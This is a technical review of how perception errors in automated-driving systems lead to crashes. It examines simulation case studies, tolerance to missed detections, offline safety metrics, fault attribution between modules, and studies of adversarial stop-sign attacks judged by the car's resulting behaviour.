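| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.5 | −24.38 | crash |
| 28 mph, 50 m | not given | +9.93 | no crash |
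| 24 mph, 35 m | not given | +7.40 | no crash |
| 25 mph, 45 m | not given | +7.67 | no crash |
| 27 mph, 45 m (control) | 1.0 | +9.09 | no crash |
| 31 mph, 56 m (control) | 0.0 | +12.41 | no crash |

The control runs are the best evidence in the case study that perception caused the crashes. At 27 mph and 45 metres, the speed, distance, brightness and controller were the same in both runs. Moving the car from the middle of the road to the right raised the robustness value from −23.86 to +9.09. In this model, lateral position affects only the picture, so the difference must come from AlexNet's label. On a real road, a car further to the side might not be in the way, but the model includes only the distance along the road and treats the car as an obstacle wherever it stands.

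The negative robustness values show that the cars crashed, but the sizes of the values are a poor measure of how bad the crashes were. The three cars started at speeds between 25 and 31 mph, but their robustness values differ by less than a metre. A faster car should travel noticeably further past the obstacle, so the values probably depend on how the model behaves after the collision, which is not how a real car would behave.

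The paper does not explain why the car avoids a crash when it starts at 24 mph and 35 metres but not at 25 mph and 40 metres, and it does not show the pictures from the three safe runs. But a classifier that missed the other car in every picture would cause a crash from any start in the region of uncertainty, so AlexNet must have recognised that car at least once in each safe run.

The two runs at 25 mph support the same conclusion. The car crashed when it started 40 metres from the obstacle and stopped safely when it started 45 metres away. Without a warning from the camera, it would brake only once the radar detected the obstacle at 30 metres, so the extra five metres at the start are unlikely to have prevented a crash.

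AlexNet may have missed the car at the start of these runs and recognised it later, as in the worked example where misreading only the first picture did no harm. Or the approximation may have predicted a miss when AlexNet recognised the car from the beginning, in which case the runs contain no perception error. A figure in the journal version marks the safe runs as "benign" misclassifications, which favours the first explanation. But the paper gives at most one picture per run and does not describe how the picture changes as the car approaches, so the three safe runs are weak evidence on how often perception errors are harmless. The paper also presents all six runs as examples, without the total number of replays, so they do not provide a failure rate.

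### A misreading that changed nothing

Dreossi and colleagues also followed up the isolated failure of Inception-v3. Its distance parameter of 0.0244 corresponds to 4.88 metres. From that distance, the car crashes at every starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever the classifier outputs, so the misreading did not cause these crashes.

This replay seems to conflict with *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, from a year later, which shows two pictures that Inception-v3 misread. In one, the other car is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, a car is driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, which the paper calls a corner case that could lead to a safety violation. That description fits the picture at 4.88 metres, though the paper does not give its coordinates. If it is the same picture, the replay had already shown that the brake behaves the same way whatever label Inception-v3 gives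 it. The later paper's requirement of a gap of at least 2 metres does not change this, because the classifier still has no influence at 4.88 metres.

The search found this picture only because it sampled the whole cube. A search limited to distances in the region of uncertainty would have skipped everything below 30 metres. It would have missed this interesting error by Inception-v3, but no failures of this braking system.

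### The cow detector

The second case study is a car that brakes for cows in Udacity's simulator, which uses the Unity game engine and generates the camera images itself. The car follows a fixed route and brakes to a complete stop once its eight-layer network detects a cow. The requirement is again "no collision".

Dreossi and colleagues trained the network on 800 road pictures and validated it on another 200, of which it mislabelled ten, an accuracy of 0.95. They then varied the cow's position by up to 4 metres to either side, the direction it faced, and the intensity of the red colour channel. They sampled the cube formed by these three parameters twice, once with a Halton sequence and once with a grid. Both samples contained a cluster of misread pictures in the same corner of the cube. One sample also contained an isolated misreading among correct labels. The validation accuracy did not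 reveal the cluster because it is an average over pictures that nobody had arranged by the cow's position or colour.

This study skipped M+ and M−, and none of the three numbers was the distance to the cow, so nothing linked a misread picture to a particular starting speed and distance. Dreossi and colleagues instead ran simulations with the misread pictures found by sampling. They report that "most" of the simulations ended in a collision, but don't give the number of runs or collisions.

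In this simulator, a single detection in time stops the car, so a collision happens only if the network keeps missing the cow, as it grows larger in the picture, until it is too late to brake. The misread pictures that led to collisions were therefore part of longer stretches of misses. Such stretches are a more serious weakness than ten wrong labels out of 200 would suggest, but without the number of runs we can't tell how common they were.

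## Why do some perception errors do no harm?

Three of the six AlexNet replays from the region of uncertainty ended without a crash, although the search had picked their pictures as likely misses. A perception error is harmless if the closed loop still meets its requirement. This depends on the other sensors, the software between the detector and the brakes, and where the car is when the error happens.

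### What absorbs an error

Sometimes a perception error does no harm because another sensor detects the obstacle. Below about 27 mph, the simple brake's classifier can miss a car ahead in every picture without causing a crash, because the radar alone is enough to prevent one. Missing an object can also be harmless if the car has detected another one nearby. A car that already brakes hard for a lorry would brake no harder if it also detected the van beside the lorry.

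An error can also be harmless because the controller would act the same way without it. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, half a second after detecting an obstacle, needs about 43 metres to stop. If its detector misses a broken-down lorry from 200 to 180 metres away and then detects it, the miss has no effect, because the car would not have braked yet. Misses that begin after the car has stopped don't matter either. Misses during braking are harmless only if the controller keeps braking until the car stops, and some controllers release the brake when the detection disappears.

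Many missed objects do no harm because they are not in the vehicle's path. A detector can miss a whole row of parked cars without affecting a car that drives past them. Which misses matter therefore depends on the path the controller plans. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a human driver, who checks the blind spot before changing lanes but not when driving straight on, because a car there would only matter for the lane change.

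The tracker, a program between the detector and the planner (the part of the controller that chooses the path and speed), often removes brief errors. It links detections from successive frames into one record per object and predicts the object's position when a detection is missing. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a tracker that drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. Trackers can also filter out phantoms. In the driving system tested in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), an object reaches the planner only after the tracker has followed it for four consecutive frames, so a phantom that lasts three frames has no effect. This rule also makes every real object reach the planner a few frames late.

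A cautious controller leaves room to correct for a perception error. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second normally brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, which brings it to a stop in 100 metres. If it starts braking a second late, it has 80 metres left and can still stop in time by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared.

In other situations the crash is unavoidable before the error happens. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view only 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Even with a perfect detector, a half-second delay leaves only 20 metres for braking, and at 6 metres per second squared the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second. A miss here doesn't cause the system to break its requirement, but it isn't harmless. It makes the crash worse, because a car that never detects the obstacle hits it at 20 metres per second.

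The two maps in Algorithm 1 account for only some of these mechanisms. The car is safe even with the always-wrong model M− wherever another sensor is enough or the object stays out of the path, and it is unsafe even with M+ wherever the crash is unavoidable, so the subtraction removes all of those situations. Timing, tracking and slack protect the car only against errors that end soon enough. M− never recovers, so situations where these three would help stay in the region of uncertainty. There, a tester needs to know how long an error has to last before it does harm.

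### How many frames can a detector miss?

For a stationary obstacle, the answer comes from adding up three distances. A car drives at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. Its detector misses the obstacle for m seconds and then recognises it for good. The car keeps its speed during the miss and during a further delay r, while the software and brakes respond, and then brakes at a constant deceleration a. It travels v × m during the miss, v × r during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. The gap that remains when it stops is

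d − v(m + r) − v²/(2a)

and the miss is harmless if this is positive. The gap is also the run's robustness value for "no collision". Solving for m shows that a harmless miss must be shorter than

(d − v²/(2a))/v − r

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 60 metres away, the car can travel another 26.7 metres, which takes 1.33 seconds, before it must brake. A half-second delay before braking reduces that to 0.83 seconds. At 20 frames per second, 16 missed frames last 0.80 seconds and 17 last 0.85, so the car still stops in time after 16 consecutive misses but hits the obstacle after 17.

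| Consecutive misses | Gap left (m) | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) | Speed at impact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 4.0 | no crash |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | no crash |
| 16 | 0.7 | 5.9 | no crash |
| 17 | −0.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | −3.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 30 | −13.3 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

At this speed and frame rate, the car gets one metre closer to the obstacle with each missed frame. It can therefore miss 36 frames without crashing if the obstacle is 80 metres away, 20 more than if it is 60 metres away. At 44 metres, a single missed frame causes a crash, because the car needs 43.3 metres to stop even if it detects the obstacle at once. If the car has no other sensor, the 80-metre and 44-metre starts both lie in the region of uncertainty, even though almost two seconds of misses do no harm from 80 metres.

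The tolerance also depends heavily on the road. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs exactly 60 metres to stop, so it cannot tolerate any missed detection at that distance.

The formula assumes that all the misses come first and that the car holds its speed meanwhile. Salay and colleagues studied the less favourable case, in which the car is already braking for a stopped car when its detector starts missing it. Their vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and detects objects with LiDAR at 10 frames per second. It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can reach 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. Using physics and simulation, they found that the worst interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. If the vehicle stops braking there and accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, or five frames when rounded up, it can no longer avoid a collision. Their tracker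 compensates for the first nine misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times for this to happen.

The paper's figure of 0.48 seconds is easy to check. The vehicle has slowed to 7.9 metres per second when the interruption begins. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking needs 15.4 metres. If it had held its speed, the interruption could have lasted 1.09 seconds. The controller accelerates because the missing detection makes the road appear empty, and this more than halves the longest safe interruption.

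A crash in this scenario requires at least 14 misses, but 14 misses don't always cause one. According to Salay and colleagues, two separate runs of nine misses are harmless because the tracker compensates for both. To be safe, they still count every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash.

An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 10%, only about one approach in 1,200 would contain 14 or more misses. But errors in successive frames often share a cause. The paper's example is a car whose reflective surface makes a detector misjudge the car's position, an error that would recur in every frame. A low error rate per frame therefore doesn't rule out a long run of errors in one approach.

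The numbers nine and five are also specific to one tracker, one vehicle and one frame rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses both for a detector that works on two-dimensional images. At 20 frames per second, an interruption of 0.48 seconds would last ten frames instead of five.

### Estimating the harm from recordings

The same formula can be solved for the braking instead of the time:

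a = v²/(2(d − v(m + r)))

This gives the third column of the table. For a stationary obstacle, it is also the score Kaul and colleagues compute for a missed object. They evaluate it in every frame of the miss, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and keep the highest value. A miss is critical if that value is at least 4 metres per second squared. In the example at 60 metres, the score starts at 3.7 and reaches 4 after four missed frames, long before a crash becomes unavoidable. A critical score therefore means the car would have to brake firmly, but many critical misses would still end without a collision.

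The recorded driving came from nuScenes, which has 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, and from Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, for 42% of the missed objects that required braking at more than 3 metres per second squared, the time to collision at current speeds never fell below two seconds, a common warning threshold. This happens in the worked example, where the obstacle is still 2.2 seconds away after 16 misses but the car has to brake at almost 6 metres per second squared.

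Unlike the region of uncertainty, this score needs no controller or simulation. But it doesn't account for backup sensors, and the filter that selects which objects to score has no information about lanes. The filter keeps an object if the two vehicles could touch within five seconds when accelerating, braking or swerving within set limits. It kept 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms. A stricter filter, which follows only one predicted path for each vehicle, kept 2% and 1%. The number of errors that look dangerous therefore depends mostly on assumptions about how the vehicles will move.

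Earlier work approached that question by drawing a perception safety zone around the car and counting only the errors inside it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines such zones with responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for safe distances, and lowers a detector's score for each relevant object it misses. Under these rules, another vehicle is relevant if it and the car would collide when both brake to a stop. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, object that the other driver may swerve instead of braking, so a vehicle outside the zone could still hit the car.

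Their own zone contains every situation from which some combination of steering by either vehicle and speed changes by the other vehicle could cause a collision before the car has stopped. They describe a situation by five numbers: the other vehicle's relative position (two numbers), its relative heading, and both speeds. Their method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, starts from the situations in which the vehicles overlap and works backwards in time. For each of 7.2 million grid points, it computes the smallest distance the two vehicles could reach. The zone consists of the points where this distance is negative. The computation took 228 seconds, and looking up an object afterwards takes 4.5 milliseconds.

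Topan and colleagues tested the zone on phantom vehicles in nuScenes. They required that a phantom not make the car brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. Of 4,644 phantoms, 35 were inside the zone. A circle with the car's stopping distance as its radius contained 305 phantoms but left out 13 of those 35, because its radius does not depend on how fast the other vehicle is approaching.

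The safety zone resembles the unsafe set under M−, but replaces the controller with a worst-case assumption. It should be larger than the region of uncertainty, provided that the real controller reacts at least as fast and brakes at least as hard as Topan and colleagues assume. Built for missed obstacles instead of phantoms, it would also include situations where even perfect perception could not prevent a crash, since a collision is possible there too. But an engineer can keep the same zone when the controller changes. A follow-up, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023), computes separate zones for specific manoeuvres. These are up to 76% smaller and still contain every dangerous situation under the stated assumptions.

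### Asking the planner

None of these estimates consults the software that decides what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score a detector by its effect on a plan. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will go next, given the objects around it. They run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how far the two predictions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the planner gives driving on a probability of 0.9 and stopping 0.1 when it receives the true objects, but 0.5 each when it receives the detector's. The divergence is then

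0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

PKL compares predicted probabilities for small squares of road at several future moments and adds up the divergences. A detector scores zero if it is perfect or if its errors leave the prediction unchanged.

Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and standard scores differed on which detection was worse, and people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This shows that PKL matches intuitions about danger, but not that the errors it scores highly cause crashes. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, then scored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that PKL correlated only somewhat with average precision, the standard detection score. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that PKL requires a trained planner and that its size is hard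 to interpret. An engineer can't tell from a value of 0.37 whether the car would brake late or only drift slightly to the left.

In a simpler test, Pham and colleagues insert a hypothetical object at one position on the road and check whether the planner's action changes. They repeat this over a grid of positions to find what they call the decision-sensitivity field, the places where an unseen object would change the current action.

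The main test uses a controller that decelerates if an object in the car's path requires braking of at least 1 metre per second squared, brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5, and otherwise keeps its speed. For a car at 10 metres per second and a stationary object at distance d, the required braking is v²/(2d). While the car keeps its speed, the field, meaning the region where an object would change the controller's action, extends 50 metres ahead. Once the car is decelerating, the field shrinks to about 14 metres. During hard braking it is empty, because no stronger action exists.

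The purpose is to save computation while driving. A detector first processes the whole picture at low resolution, then uses higher resolution only for the field and the objects that justify the current action. On nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Argoverse-HD, this method led to the same action as a full high-resolution search in about 98% of frames, with about a quarter of the pixels. Most frames require no braking, so such a match is easy to achieve. A harder test is how many relevant objects the method recovers after the low-resolution pass has missed them. It recovered 41%, 51% and 75% on the three datasets, while randomly placed image regions of the same size recovered 8–18%, so the planner's answers do seem to locate the places where a miss would matter.

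The decision-sensitivity field and the region of uncertainty both depend on a particular controller. The region contains the starting conditions from which a permanently wrong detector could make a run unsafe, while the field contains the positions where an object would change the controller's action at a given moment. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, an object 50 metres ahead is inside the field, although the car could ignore it for more than three seconds and still stop by braking at 6 metres per second squared. Conversely, the field is empty while a phantom is making the car brake hard, and a real object further along the road will matter only once the phantom disappears. Pham and colleagues deal with this by checking the detections behind the current action and repeating the process whenever the action changes.

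### What recordings leave out

All these methods evaluate an error at one moment or along a recorded drive. In the closed loop, the controller keeps making decisions after the error, and these can undo its effects or make them worse.

Kaul and colleagues analyse a scene in which the detector misses a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. The braking score reaches its upper limit of 10 metres per second squared. But a planner that recognised the vehicle late could still have steered around it with a gentle lane change, at a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared.

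In other recordings, an error looks less dangerous than it is. In an Argoverse 2 drive, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the score peaked at only 2.4 and then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. The recorded car slowed even though this detector had missed the vehicle, but a car that relied on this detector alone would have had no reason to brake, and the score would have kept rising.

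The scores for phantoms have the opposite problem. For each phantom, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking demand by the time the phantom lasts. The highest score on nuScenes is a loss of 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h, which is impossible for a car. A car that reacted to the phantom would have slowed within seconds, and the demand would have fallen, but the recorded car drove on. The score also ranks a phantom that demands mild braking for 12 seconds above one that demands hard braking for 1.5 seconds, even though the second might be more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

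Philion and colleagues state the corresponding assumption that nobody receives new observations during the predicted seconds. Topan and colleagues note that they apply their zone to single frames, although planners usually tolerate short errors, and that they have not yet tested it in a closed loop.

Schreier and colleagues ran 16 versions of LiDAR detectors on 36 routes in CARLA and compared the number of collisions with several scores computed from logs of the same drives. One score measured how far the planner's path moved when it received the detected objects instead of the true ones, and its correlation with collisions was 0.77. For a variant that looked only at the end of the path, the correlation was 0.65. Average precision, which ignores the planner, had a correlation of 0.90, or 0.96 when closer objects counted for more. The planner-based scores did worse even though they used the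 same planner that drove the car.

With only 16 data points, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the ranking of the scores is uncertain. The result also concerns whole detectors rather than individual errors. A better detector probably makes fewer errors of both kinds, harmful and harmless, so counting all errors can rank detectors well without identifying which errors cause a crash. Developers want a reliable shortcut because computing the scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the drives.

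In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) studied driving models that plan from sensor data. Errors on recorded data correlated even more weakly with results in simulated driving than earlier studies had reported, because small errors can build up into collisions. Their alternative score, which uses the model's uncertainty to find moments where errors are likely, improved the correlation by over 13%.

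Pham and colleagues ran a closed-loop test on 155 braking routes in CARLA, three times each. Their method missed 0.28 necessary braking episodes per run, compared with 0.33 for the full high-resolution search and 0.44 for low resolution alone. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4%, 1.1% and 1.5% of runs, respectively. That is about two, five and seven collisions in 465 runs, too few to show that examining the places where the planner is sensitive prevents crashes.

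## How often do perception errors cause failures in complete driving systems?

Testers can measure how often perception errors cause crashes by running a driving system through a situation it handles safely, then repeating the situation with the perception model's output corrupted. They can also collect crashes and check which ones better perception would have prevented. Researchers have tried both methods, and their results range from almost never to almost always, depending on the kind of error, how long it lasts and how fast the car is going.

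### Distorting the output of a working detector

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of the first kind in *MoDitector*, as groundwork for a testing tool. They tested Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction of other vehicles' paths, planning and control. They repeated 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven in CARLA without a failure, adding noise to the output of one module at a time.

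The perception tests enlarged, shrank or shifted each box the detector drew around an object. The percentages in the table are the maximum size of this distortion, not the share of boxes affected. The prediction and planning tests moved the points of the predicted or planned path by up to a set distance. The table gives the share of scenarios that then ended in failure, averaged over three repeats.

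| Module | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (up to 10%) | 6% (up to 20%) | 19% (up to 50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (up to 0.1 m) | 17% (up to 0.5 m) | 45% (up to 1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (up to 0.1 m) | 15% (up to 0.2 m) | 31% (up to 0.5 m) |

The paper's average failure rate is 6%, but its three repeats gave 3%, 1% and 9%, which average 4.3%. By either figure, Pylot completed more than 90% of scenarios without failure when every bounding box was wrong by up to 20%. These results don't show that perception matters less than prediction, because nobody knows how many centimetres of prediction error correspond to a 20% distortion of a box.

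The 19% figure is rough. The three repeats produced 29, 9 and 18 failures in 100 scenarios. Chance alone would rarely produce that spread, so something else probably differed between the repeats. The scenarios also came from earlier searches for crashes. Although they had ended safely, they were probably closer to a crash than ordinary traffic is, so the same noise might do less harm on an average drive.

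A bigger problem is that the experiment's errors differ from those of real detectors. The experiment never removed or added boxes, so it contains no missed cars or phantom detections. The noise also appears to be random for every box, and a tracker can easily smooth out an error that points left in one frame and right in the next. Real errors often last longer, like the misjudged position of the reflective car mentioned earlier. The experiment therefore measures how well Pylot handles inaccurate boxes, but provides little evidence about lasting misses.

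### Flickering errors and lasting errors

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) compared flickering errors with persistent ones. They inserted six kinds of hallucination, their term for any false output of a perception system, between the perception and control software of a simulated car. The car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars, driving at up to 54 km/h, had the right of way. Its controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in one of them.

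The study comprises 8,695 runs without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The runs without injected errors still include simulated sensor noise, so they don't represent perfect perception. The paper reports its results as odds ratios, where the odds are crashes divided by safe runs. Converting its regression output to crash rates gives about 1.3% without injected errors and 3.9% with them, and the same conversion gives a rate for each kind of error.

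| Injected error | Odds of a crash relative to no injection | Implied crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| A crossing car goes missing | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| A blind region on the left | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| All cars appear rotated by a fixed angle | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A phantom car | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Perception lags behind | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| All distances wrong by a common factor | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% |

The effects varied widely within each kind of error. When the injection removed or duplicated the first crossing car, the odds of a crash rose sixfold. They rose fivefold for the second car but fell to a quarter of the normal odds for the third. Rotating the cars' apparent positions to the right by 10 degrees or more multiplied the odds by four to seven, but a 5-degree rotation to the right and every rotation to the left made no significant difference. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect,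 while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A crossing car at full speed covers 4.4 metres in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds.

Nascimento and colleagues attribute the pattern to the layout of the junction, where all the traffic comes from the left. A different junction would probably produce a different ranking. Distance errors may be harmful even at this junction. Only about 480 runs contained them, and the uncertainty interval for their odds ratio is 0.68 to 2.74, so the data are compatible with almost a tripling of the odds.

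The most useful part of the study compares intermittent errors with permanent ones. Each run had an error probability between 1% and 50%. In the intermittent runs, the simulator drew a new random number every 14.5 milliseconds to decide whether the error was present. In the permanent runs, it drew one number at the start, so the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. Averaged over all runs, perception was therefore wrong about 18% of the time in both groups.

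About 3.0% of the intermittent runs and 4.8% of the permanent runs crashed, compared with 1.3% of runs without injected errors. The same total amount of error therefore caused about twice as many additional crashes when it was concentrated in a few runs. About 82% of the permanent runs contained no error. If those crashed at the 1.3% rate, about one in five of the runs with a lasting error crashed. The paper describes no tracker between perception and control, and with one the flickering errors might have done even less damage.

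The paper's other safety measure, the closest distance between the car and the crossing traffic, is harder to trust. It averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 7.02 metres with them, which Nascimento and colleagues interpret as a hidden risk even where crashes did not increase. In the permanent runs the average fell by 1.73 metres. But if 82% of those runs contained no error, the average could have fallen by at most 1.57 metres, even if the distance in every other run had been zero. The drop was also almost as large at an error probability of 1% as at 50%. Some other difference between the two groups of runs must explain part of the drop. The crash figures look sounder, because the odds of a crash did not rise significantly at error probabilities of 1% and 5%.

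### Attacks on detectors, and what the car then does

Security researchers have published many physical attacks on detectors, such as a printed pattern that makes a detector overlook a stop sign. They usually report how often the detector fails, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked how often such attacks make a car drive past the sign. They tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors. They filmed altered signs on a real road and measured how often each detector recognised them at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a speed controller, whose detector recognised the sign at those rates.

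The five combinations fooled the detector in 71%, 53%, 53%, 41% and 5% of frames. In ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph, none of them made the car pass the stop line.

The detector-level figures are averages over distances from 4 to 45 metres, and most of the successes happened far away. The attack that scored 71% targeted YOLO v2, which did not recognise even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands in its average are beyond 20 metres, so they counted as successes even though the detector would have missed the sign anyway. The attacks were much weaker closer to the car. At 30 mph the car has to start braking about 15 metres before the line, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still recognised one of the altered signs in 90% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep the sign.

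Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance. The average success rate against the detectors rose from 55% to 73% overall, and from 31% to 69% over the distances that decide whether the car stops in time. The share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to about 70%. A tester who looked only at the overall average would have seen a moderate improvement in the attack and missed the change in the car's behavior.

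The original result of no violations depends on the set-up. In a further test at 35 mph, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings, when the car braked gently at 3.4 metres per second squared, but never when it braked at 6 metres per second squared. When the researchers repeated the study with an attack that hides pedestrians, the original version caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, compared with 82% for the redesigned one. The original caused collisions in at most 20% of runs with any detector at 25 mph, but in 60% to 100% at 35 mph.

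The simulation also decided independently for each frame whether the detector missed the sign. One of the tested trackers drops an object only after six misses in a row. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of missing the sign in any given six consecutive frames is about one in a million. If real misses come in clusters, as the example of the reflective car suggests, the tracker would lose the sign more often than it did in the simulation.

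### Tracing a crash back to one module

Working backwards from a crash requires a rule for deciding which module caused it. MoDitector, a tool built by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, attributes a collision to a module if only that module made an error in the last half second before impact. It evaluates each module based on the input that module received, so that one module's mistakes don't count against the next. For example, the planner has made an error if its path runs into an object where the earlier modules predicted the object would be, even if the real object was elsewhere.

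Before building the tool, Wang and colleagues applied the rule to 363 crashes that two existing search programs had found in Pylot, each running for six hours. Perception alone caused 15 of them (4%). Another 237 could not be attributed to a single module, typically because several had made errors. These figures are the study's closest approximation to natural frequencies, although they come from programs that were searching for crashes.

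MoDitector looks for crashes that one chosen module causes. Its search favours scenarios in which that module makes large errors, the others make small ones, and the car comes close to another vehicle. When targeting perception, it found an average of 55.3 such crashes across four traffic situations, compared with 18.3 for the best of the other tools. For prediction the figures were 75.3 and 25.3, for planning 71.7 and 34.3, and for control 14.3 and 7.0. These numbers compare search methods, so they aren't evidence that prediction causes more crashes on the road than perception does.

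To check the rule, Wang, Cheng and colleagues reran the perception crashes and replaced the detector's boxes with the true ones, starting at the first error in the last half second. This prevented 89% of the crashes. Making the same substitution throughout a run gives the system's perfect-perception model. But braking at 6 metres per second squared for half a second shortens the distance a car travels by only 0.75 metres. Most of these crashes must therefore have been narrow enough for a small correction to avoid, or else some reruns ended differently by chance. The paper doesn't report how many of the crashes recur when they are rerun with nothing replaced.

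The half-second window also excludes many crashes in which perception is clearly at fault. In the earlier example, a car at 20 metres per second misses an obstacle 60 metres away for 17 frames and hits it 3.5 seconds after the last missed frame, so under the rule the crash would not count as a perception failure. The error score, as printed, averages only over the objects that the detector found, so missing a car completely leaves the score unchanged. It also gives distant objects less credit. If the only car detected is more than halfway to the edge of the detection range, even a perfect box around it counts as an error. The 55.3 crashes are better described as crashes in which the perception score was bad at the end and the other scores were good.

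*Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines a camera and a radar to locate the vehicle ahead. Sometimes one sensor is right but the software relies on the other. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera model had low confidence that anything was there. Openpilot ignores all vehicles ahead if the camera model's confidence is below 50%, unless the car is moving slowly and something is close, so it kept accelerating and hit the cyclist.

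The researchers first searched for crashes in CARLA, favouring runs in which the software often picked the wrong sensor. They then repeated each crash with a single change: from that point on, the software always used whichever sensor was closer to the truth. If the crash disappeared, they attributed it to a fusion error, and otherwise they discarded it.

This reasoning only works if nothing else changes between the two runs. At first, the delay in passing data between the simulator and Openpilot depended on how busy the computer was, and that alone could decide whether the car crashed. The researchers therefore made the two programs wait for each other at every step. They then reran 100 crashes and 100 safe runs unchanged, and all 200 ended as before, so a crash that disappears in the modified run must have disappeared because of the modification. They found more than 150 fusion errors this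 way.

Choosing the wrong sensor was often harmless. In one of the four combinations of road and fusion software, runs without a collision contained about as many wrong choices as runs in which wrong choices caused a crash. A typical harmless case was a wrong distance to a vehicle far ahead.

The test can miss fusion errors, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. If both sensors are somewhat wrong, using only the more accurate one may still lead to a crash that a better combination of the two would have avoided. The test also doesn't show that fusion was the only cause. In the cyclist's case, a camera model that recognised the cyclist would also have prevented the crash, so the same test would count the camera as a cause. MoDitector excludes such crashes, while this test keeps them. The percentage of crashes attributed to perception therefore depends on the rule, and under this test the percentages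 for different modules can add up to more than 100.

### Do offline scores predict closed-loop driving?

The best evidence so far on detectors comes from Schreier and colleagues, who compared a small sample and found that average precision correlated well with collisions. Most recent comparisons concern end-to-end driving models, networks that take in camera images and output a planned path. A developer can score such a model offline, or in open loop, by comparing its planned path with the human driver's path in a recording.

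The latest papers question how well offline scores predict closed-loop driving. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts Openpilot's driving model, reports that some models now score close to human drivers on the offline benchmark NAVSIM, but that these scores only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies where offline gains did not reliably make driving safer, and where further training on offline scores could reduce the safety margin in exchange for progress along the route.

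Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results to measure the link between open-loop metrics and closed-loop driving. Their closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each mistake, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for driving too slowly.

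The traditional offline score, the average distance between the planned and the human path, did not reliably predict driving scores. Among seven models, the one with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always goes with better driving, but the ranks in its table give −0.14. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

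NAVSIM does better because it checks what the planned path would lead to. It simulates four seconds of driving along the path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and combines several results:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Across eight models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to almost 1. The progress term alone had a correlation of 0.83, while the collision term alone had only 0.45.

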